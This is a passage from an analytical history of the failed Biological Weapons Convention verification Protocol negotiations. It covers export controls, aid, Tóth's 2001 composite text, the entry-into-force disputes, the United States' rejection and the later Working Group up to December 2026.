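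Under the non-aligned proposal, the buyer would provide an end-user certificate, which the exporter would normally have to accept. If the exporter had doubts, the two governments would consult. If the exporter then refused the sale, the buyer could appeal to the panel. The exporter would have to reveal the report behind its refusal or defend its decision without its best evidence, and if it lost the vote, it would have to allow the sale. This would let legitimate laboratories buy fermenters, but a well-hidden weapons programme might also be able to buy them.

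Under Article 7, the exporter could still refuse. The buyer could ask for consultations and offer more information about its plans, but the exporter could refuse again. The refusal would not appear in the annual figures, which covered only exports, whereas China's plan would have required the exporter to declare it. If a second country then sold the laboratory a fermenter, that sale would count towards the second country's annual total. If the first country learned of the sale, it could raise its concerns with the second.

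The rest of the Protocol might help the buyer a little. If its vaccine work met the declaration triggers, it would have to declare the laboratory, and international staff might visit. A good visit could make the exporter more willing to sell next time, as Pearson and colleagues hoped. But the host controlled access during visits, so an exporter with a worrying intelligence report would have limited reason to change its mind.

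### Aid and the Cooperation Committee

The non-aligned states also wanted the Protocol to guarantee practical help. Ward says they treated the Convention as an economic development agreement which richer countries had failed to honour. Some proposed a legal duty to help pay for new laboratories, research institutes and vaccine plants in developing countries. Western governments rejected this. They also opposed a clause committing states to any further measures the Conference of States Parties might approve, because developing countries would have a majority there and the cost was open-ended.

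Iran led the campaign for a Cooperation Committee to oversee this work. Western delegations feared it would become a permanent platform for criticising their aid programmes and demanding more money. They eventually accepted the committee in principle, and the argument turned to who would control it. The United States wanted membership open to every party and decisions by consensus, which would have given each member a veto. The non-aligned states wanted seats distributed by region and decisions by majority.

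Tóth's proposal on membership was closer to the non-aligned position. Article 14 of his text provided for a committee of 57, with one more seat for each region than it had on the Executive Council. Africa, Asia and the Pacific, and Latin America and the Caribbean would together have held 36 seats. The committee could monitor trade and cooperation and make recommendations to the Executive Council. The organisation would also have had a department for cooperation. Tóth kept the clause on further measures.

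Ward writes that the composite text largely avoided the more radical demands on Article X. That is accurate for export controls but less accurate for aid. Article 14 gave developing countries a forum to complain about refused exports, though it gave nobody the power to reverse a refusal.

The two sides also competed over the limited number of visits. In September 1999 the non-aligned states proposed that, when requests for technical assistance visits exceeded the planned number, the organisation should make room by cutting randomly selected visits, which were a means of checking declarations. In a year with 120 visits, 100 requests for assistance would have left 20 random visits, and 120 requests would have left none. Ward took the proposal as a sign that many non-aligned delegations were indifferent to biological weapons. It may equally have reflected the priorities of countries that needed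 help with biosafety and disease control more than reports on foreign laboratories. Tóth's guaranteed minimum of transparency visits prevented requests for assistance from crowding out these checks.

### Divisions among the non-aligned states

Brazil, Chile and South Africa were more willing to compromise and welcomed Tóth's composite text as a basis for further work. Brazil's ambassador, who ran the negotiations on cooperation, was "very pleased" with the text and thought it offered "politically viable" solutions to disputes over technology transfers. Mexico signed the nine-state paper on export controls but also welcomed the composite text.

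Two of the nine, Mexico and India, later joined the Australia Group, which they had criticised. The WTO's *International export regulations and controls* lists Mexico as a participant from 2013 and India from 2018, though Varma dates India's entry to 2013. Varma explains that after the Protocol failed, India looked for other ways to meet the needs of its growing chemical and biotechnology industries. China and Pakistan kept to the multilateral approach. In 2016, according to the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs, they proposed a mechanism for export control and international cooperation under the Convention.

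## The 2001 composite text, its reception and its rejection

By early 2001 delegations had made no measurable progress on the rolling text for more than a year. According to the Harvard Sussex journal, Tóth told them that the remaining disputes were too closely connected to settle one at a time. He had consulted every delegation informally since July 2000 and circulated possible compromise wording, which covered most of the draft by the end of the February session. The Arms Control Association wrote that he reportedly held back a complete text then, largely to give the new Bush administration time to review American policy.

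Tóth issued the composite text on 30 March 2001. It was 210 pages long, compared with 343 for the rolling text. He kept the passages that were already free of brackets and wrote compromises for the rest. He told delegations that he meant to make all of them unhappy, because that would show the package was balanced. The chemical weapons and nuclear test ban talks had also needed a chairman's text to break their deadlocks.

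### The April and May session

The session opened on 23 April with a dispute over which draft to negotiate from. The rolling text still contained every national demand in brackets. A state that accepted the composite text instead would have to persuade the others to reopen a compromise in order to restore a demand.

Ten delegations backed the composite text on the first day. China, Iran and Pakistan would treat it only as reference or background material. On 2 May New Zealand spoke for itself and nine other countries from different blocs: Austria, Brazil, Chile, Guatemala, Ireland, the Netherlands, Norway, Peru and South Africa. They had concerns about visits, declarations and entry into force, but accepted the text as the basis for finishing the work. Rissanen counted some forty countries in favour by the end of that week.

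On 4 May, China, Cuba, Indonesia, Iran, Libya, Pakistan and Sri Lanka called for an immediate return to the rolling text, warning that fewer than 30 working days remained. Rissanen points out that they did not explain how a draft with 1,400 brackets would help the Group reach agreement sooner. India and Mexico did not sign the call, though they joined the same seven states in a paper on export controls three days later.

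Iran softened its position on 7 May, saying it would discuss Tóth's proposals if the rolling text remained as a "safety net". In the last week both camps took part in informal consultations on the composite text, and nobody repeated the call to return to the rolling text. China still wanted the session's report to describe the rolling text as the "only basis for negotiations". Delegations settled on "the underlying basis" and added a factual account of their work on the composite text. The Group kept both drafts, but in practice it was working from Tóth's.

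Tóth listed six areas that still needed attention: definitions, declarations, visits, transfers, investigations and entry into force. He told reporters that this was a major step forward compared with 1,400 brackets. But the six included most of the subjects governments had disagreed on since 1995, and he had little new to report from the consultations on them.

### Entry into force

Under Tóth's formula, the Protocol would take effect 180 days after 65 states had ratified it. These had to include at least nine from the Western European and other states, seven from Africa, six from Latin America and the Caribbean, four each from Eastern Europe and from East Asia and the Pacific, and three from West and South Asia. The remaining 32 could come from any region.

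Iran wanted the Protocol to enter into force only after 50 named states with advanced biological capabilities had ratified it. Its ambassador said that during the Chemical Weapons Convention negotiations, Iran had received assurances that states outside the treaty would come under pressure to join. He said these assurances had not been honoured and Iran no longer trusted promises that were not in the text. Rissanen takes the states outside the treaty to mean Israel.

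China insisted on ratification by more than half the Convention's parties, including its three depositaries (Britain, Russia and the United States), which hold the treaty's official copies. With 143 parties at the time, that meant at least 72 ratifications. The proposals differed most in how many states could each block the Protocol alone.

| Proposal | Condition | States able to block it alone |
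|---|---|---|
| Tóth | 65 ratifications, with regional quotas | None |
| Iran | Ratification by 50 listed states | Any of the 50 |
| China | More than half the parties, including the depositaries | Britain, Russia or the United States |
| The ten-country group | A simple number of ratifications | None |

China, Cuba and Libya gave some support to Iran's idea. Russia agreed that advanced states should take part, but preferred a simple total of 80. Britain had "great doubts" about how Iran had chosen the 50. Rissanen recalls that a similar list of 44 states had given each of them a practical veto over the nuclear test ban treaty. Iran's concern about outsiders was reasonable, but its remedy would have let a reluctant state keep the Protocol from taking effect for anyone.

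### The split in Washington

The American delegation stayed silent in the formal meetings until the last day. Its head, Ambassador Donald Mahley, then thanked Tóth for his explanations and said that the United States interpreted a number of provisions differently. Mahley was also leading the Bush administration's policy review.

The American government had been divided since the talks began. Ward describes two factions. One wanted to copy the Chemical Weapons Convention, with broad declarations, random inspections to check them, strong challenge investigations and a large organisation. The other thought biology too different for that model and wanted limited declarations, a small organisation and, like the first, strong challenge investigations. American policy started close to the second view and had moved to a mixture of the two by 2000. The United States accepted declarations by large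 producers and random visits to make facilities more open, but not visits to confirm that declarations were accurate. The European Union kept pressing for the full Chemical Weapons Convention model, hoping that the first faction would win.

Rosenberg, who chaired the Federation of American Scientists' working group on biological weapons and supported the Protocol, gave a similar account to a congressional subcommittee in June 2001, saying that agencies protecting their own turf had produced "virtual deadlock". Britain took the lead on compliance instead, and American objections repeatedly weakened its proposals. The Arms Control Association's *The Limits of Modest Progress* also concludes that American ambivalence made it harder to create a strong agreement. Ward and Rosenberg disagreed about almost everything else in the Protocol, which makes their shared view that Washington was too divided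 to lead more credible.

### The American rejection and the replies

The next session opened on 23 July. In the first two days, more than 50 of the 55 or so active states spoke in favour of completing the Protocol on the basis of the composite text, according to Pearson's *Strengthening the Biological Weapons Convention* (2001), a report for the Harvard Sussex journal. Brazil spoke on behalf of 36 states. On the morning of 25 July, India said the text needed "limited adjustments and not large-scale revisions".

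Mahley spoke next and said the United States could not support the text "even with changes". The full speech is in Mahley (2001), *Mahley Statement on Biological Weapons Protocol*.

Mahley argued that declarations and visits were less suited to biology than to chemistry. A limited number of plants make the immediate ingredients of chemical weapons, and they are recognisable because the materials are toxic and corrosive. An international body can therefore list them all and visit each one repeatedly. By contrast, almost any sizeable biological facility could be diverted to weapons work, and Mahley put the number of potentially relevant sites in the United States alone in the thousands or tens of thousands. States would therefore declare an almost random selection of sites, and inspectors would visit a random sample of that selection. Most visits would take place in the countries least likely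 to be building weapons. American officials had also considered the most intrusive inspections physically possible and concluded that even these would not produce accurate or complete information.

Supporters of the Protocol replied that its purpose was deterrence. Rosenberg conceded that no system could detect violations with high confidence, and said that the negotiators had never tried to design one. She relied on an argument by Douglas MacEachin, a former deputy director of the CIA, that without visits a violator would prefer to hide weapons work inside a legitimate facility, whose ordinary business would explain the equipment. Random visits would make that risky. A violator that used a secret site instead would lose its cover story and have to hide everything there, because failing to declare the site would itself be a violation. Any sign of activity could then lead to surveillance,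 a clarification procedure or an investigation.

The last part of this argument works only if the secret site meets a declaration trigger. Mahley pointed out that the exclusions would let a violator do significant work in facilities it did not have to declare, and Ward notes that equipment filling a single room could produce enough agent for a devastating attack. Rosenberg answered that many of the gaps existed because the United States had asked for them, including the size limits for biodefence laboratories and the exemption of most drug plants from visits. Mahley's randomness argument also applied only to transparency visits, because clarification visits and investigations would go to places that someone had reason to doubt.

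The United States had the largest declared biodefence programme, and Mahley said that declarations detailed enough to be useful would expose sensitive work. Pearson replied that no other participant with a biodefence programme shared this fear, and that the declarations required no national security information. On 4 September the New York Times disclosed secret American projects to create a more dangerous strain of anthrax, set up a germ-production plant using commercially available materials, and build and test a Soviet-designed bomb. Officials told the newspaper that the need to keep such projects secret was a significant reason for the rejection.

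The disclosure makes the American fear more credible, since there was specific work that officials wanted to hide. It also shows why other governments wanted declarations. The Harvard Sussex editorial of September 2001 argued that routinely declaring the location and general nature of such work would generally reassure other states, but that learning the same facts from a leak could encourage them to start questionable projects of their own.

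**Business secrets.** Mahley said that visitors could infer a company's market and profits from its production capacity, and its manufacturing advantages from the layout of a plant. He added that a company that used its right to restrict access might attract unfounded suspicion. Pearson answered that American sites would receive at most seven transparency visits a year, a tiny fraction of the inspections regulators already carried out, and that the Protocol protected commercial information better than the Chemical Weapons Convention did. Rosenberg added that visitors could not take samples, which addressed the industry's main worry, the loss of its microbial strains. These replies deal well with the loss of secrets but less well with the point about suspicion, although the visiting team's report could not comment on a refusal of access.

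Practice visits could have tested these claims. The Harvard Sussex editorial proposed trials at biodefence and industrial sites, within and between the regional groups, with the composite text as the starting point. Governments would try out declarations and visits first, then investigations. Britain, the United States and Russia had already tried inspecting one another's potentially relevant facilities in the early 1990s, with what the Arms Control Association calls mixed success. But those inspections arose from suspicions about weapons programmes, so they are a poor guide to whether a routine visit to a vaccine plant would reveal trade secrets.

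**Export controls.** At a briefing the same day, the State Department said that the Protocol risked weakening multilateral export controls. Pearson thought the opposite, because Article 7 would have obliged every party to regulate its transfers and left arrangements such as the Australia Group alone. He read the composite text correctly, but Mahley quoted a delegation as saying that week that parallel export control regimes "have to be dissolved" once the Protocol was in force. The United States therefore had reason to refuse any later concession on the point, as the consensus rule allowed, but not to abandon the talks in July.

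Mahley also said that parts of the text failed to meet American constitutional requirements and would make Senate approval unlikely, but did not list them.

Pearson called the decision a complete U-turn. Mahley maintained that the United States had voiced the same doubts since 1995, and the record partly supports him. In *Statement of U.S. Representative Donald A. Mahley* (1994), he had told the Special Conference that compliance measures must suit the particular weapons they cover. The Clinton administration had also asked, in a statement on the website of the State Department's International Information Programs, how the Protocol would protect security and business information. But in the same statement it said it still hoped for a satisfactory Protocol by 2001, so the decision that no revision could meet these doubts was new.

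### Would the talks have failed anyway?

Ward argues that the American speech only hastened a failure that was already certain. On this account, the composite text dealt with Western aims and largely avoided the demands of Russia and the more radical non-aligned states, which would therefore have blocked it. Western governments would have had to either accept a Protocol that damaged the Convention or walk away.

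Russia, joined by China, wanted to remove investigations of suspicious disease outbreaks from the text. Pakistan made its support depend on a right to refuse an investigation on national security grounds. Iran indicated that there would be no Protocol without a solution on transfers. Under the consensus rule, any one of these governments could have blocked the text.

Ward treats the seven-country call of 4 May as the point at which Tóth's attempt to force an endgame failed. This omits the following week, when Iran agreed to discuss the text and the consultations went ahead. Ward also describes the talks as "in disarray" by July, which is hard to reconcile with the opening statements. Cuba, one of the seven, said it was ready to negotiate on Tóth's text, and Iran said it was ready for give and take. Ward had left the delegation in February, so this part of the account is not first-hand.

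Precedent also counts against Ward. By Ward's own account, China and radical non-aligned states had challenged the chairman's texts in the chemical weapons and test ban talks too, and had won further concessions before those texts largely became the final treaties. Ward replies that the dissatisfaction in 2001 was broader and more intense. That may be so, but one would also expect governments bargaining for better terms to make firm demands four weeks before a deadline.

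Those who think agreement was close point to the majority in July and to how much of the text was settled by then. A comparison of the two drafts, printed in the same issue as Rosenberg's article, found that the composite text kept 15 working definitions almost unchanged, along with nearly all of the list of agents and toxins. This view explains the shock in Geneva and why so many delegations had come expecting to finish.

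It understates the difference between accepting a text as a basis for negotiation and accepting the text itself. According to Pearson's summaries of their July statements, Russia and China called for a successful Protocol but did not endorse Tóth's version. Iran said it would be flexible only if all delegations participated fully. On 3 August South Africa, a strong supporter of the Protocol, spoke of states that "continue to maintain silent reservations". In May Tóth had found the two sides "very far apart" on transfers, and nothing reported from the first days of July suggests that either had moved.

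After the American speech, several of the states that Ward blames called for the work to continue. Russia said the Group must not waste six years of effort, and Iran repeated its commitment to finishing. Ward's account has no explanation for these calls except that the states wanted to hide their own responsibility. But the calls are weak evidence that these states were willing to compromise, because once the United States had ruled out any version of the text, a government could demand its completion without giving anything up.

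Mahley complained about other states' demands on trade, but he rejected the whole approach and did not base the American decision on Ward's argument. The United States would therefore have refused the composite text even if Russia, China and Iran had accepted it unchanged.

### From August 2001 to the present

The other governments had no plan to continue without the United States. Press reports had warned of a rejection, but not such a complete one. Japan considered American participation imperative, and the European Union said that it could not be "business as usual". Pearson, writing in the Harvard Sussex journal after the session, urged the supporters to take the text to the UN General Assembly. Under Tóth's entry-into-force rule, 65 other states could have brought it into effect without the United States. In the same issue Nicholas Sims, one of Pearson's co-authors, suggested that at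 a later session the United States might let the others reach consensus and record its dissent in a footnote, as Greece and Denmark had done in NATO.

In Geneva, delegations had spent the last two weeks of the session trying to write a report. They agreed that the mandate remained in force, but not on how to describe what had happened. The United States would not accept any report that named it, or even one that mentioned "a delegation". The Western Group refused a proposal to attach all the national statements instead, because of the precedent it would set. In the early hours of 18 August the Ad Hoc Group gave up, unable to agree on a single paragraph. Pearson blamed the American rejection first, but also a lack of leadership from the European Union and the Western Group.

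The Convention's Fifth Review Conference opened on 19 November. The United States presented its alternatives to the Protocol. Brugger's *U.S. Presents Alternatives to BWC Protocol at Review Conference* describes the Protocol as a draft that no other country had opposed. On 7 December, about two hours before the conference was due to end, the American delegation proposed wording that would have terminated the Ad Hoc Group and its mandate. The parties suspended the conference until November 2002. The Group has not met since August 2001.

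The current Working Group on strengthening the Convention has compliance and verification on its agenda, along with cooperation, transparency and four other subjects. NTI's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026) reports that transfer controls were still deeply contested at the group's August 2026 session. Some states wanted easier access to materials and technology for peaceful use, while others defended their right to refuse transfers. Five days of negotiation remained after that session. The last session opened in Geneva on 7 December 2026 with the final report still under negotiation. According to Hürriyet Daily News' *AI boosting biological weapons threat*, UN Secretary-General António Guterres urged delegations to reach consensus that week so the report could go to the Tenth Review Conference in 2027.
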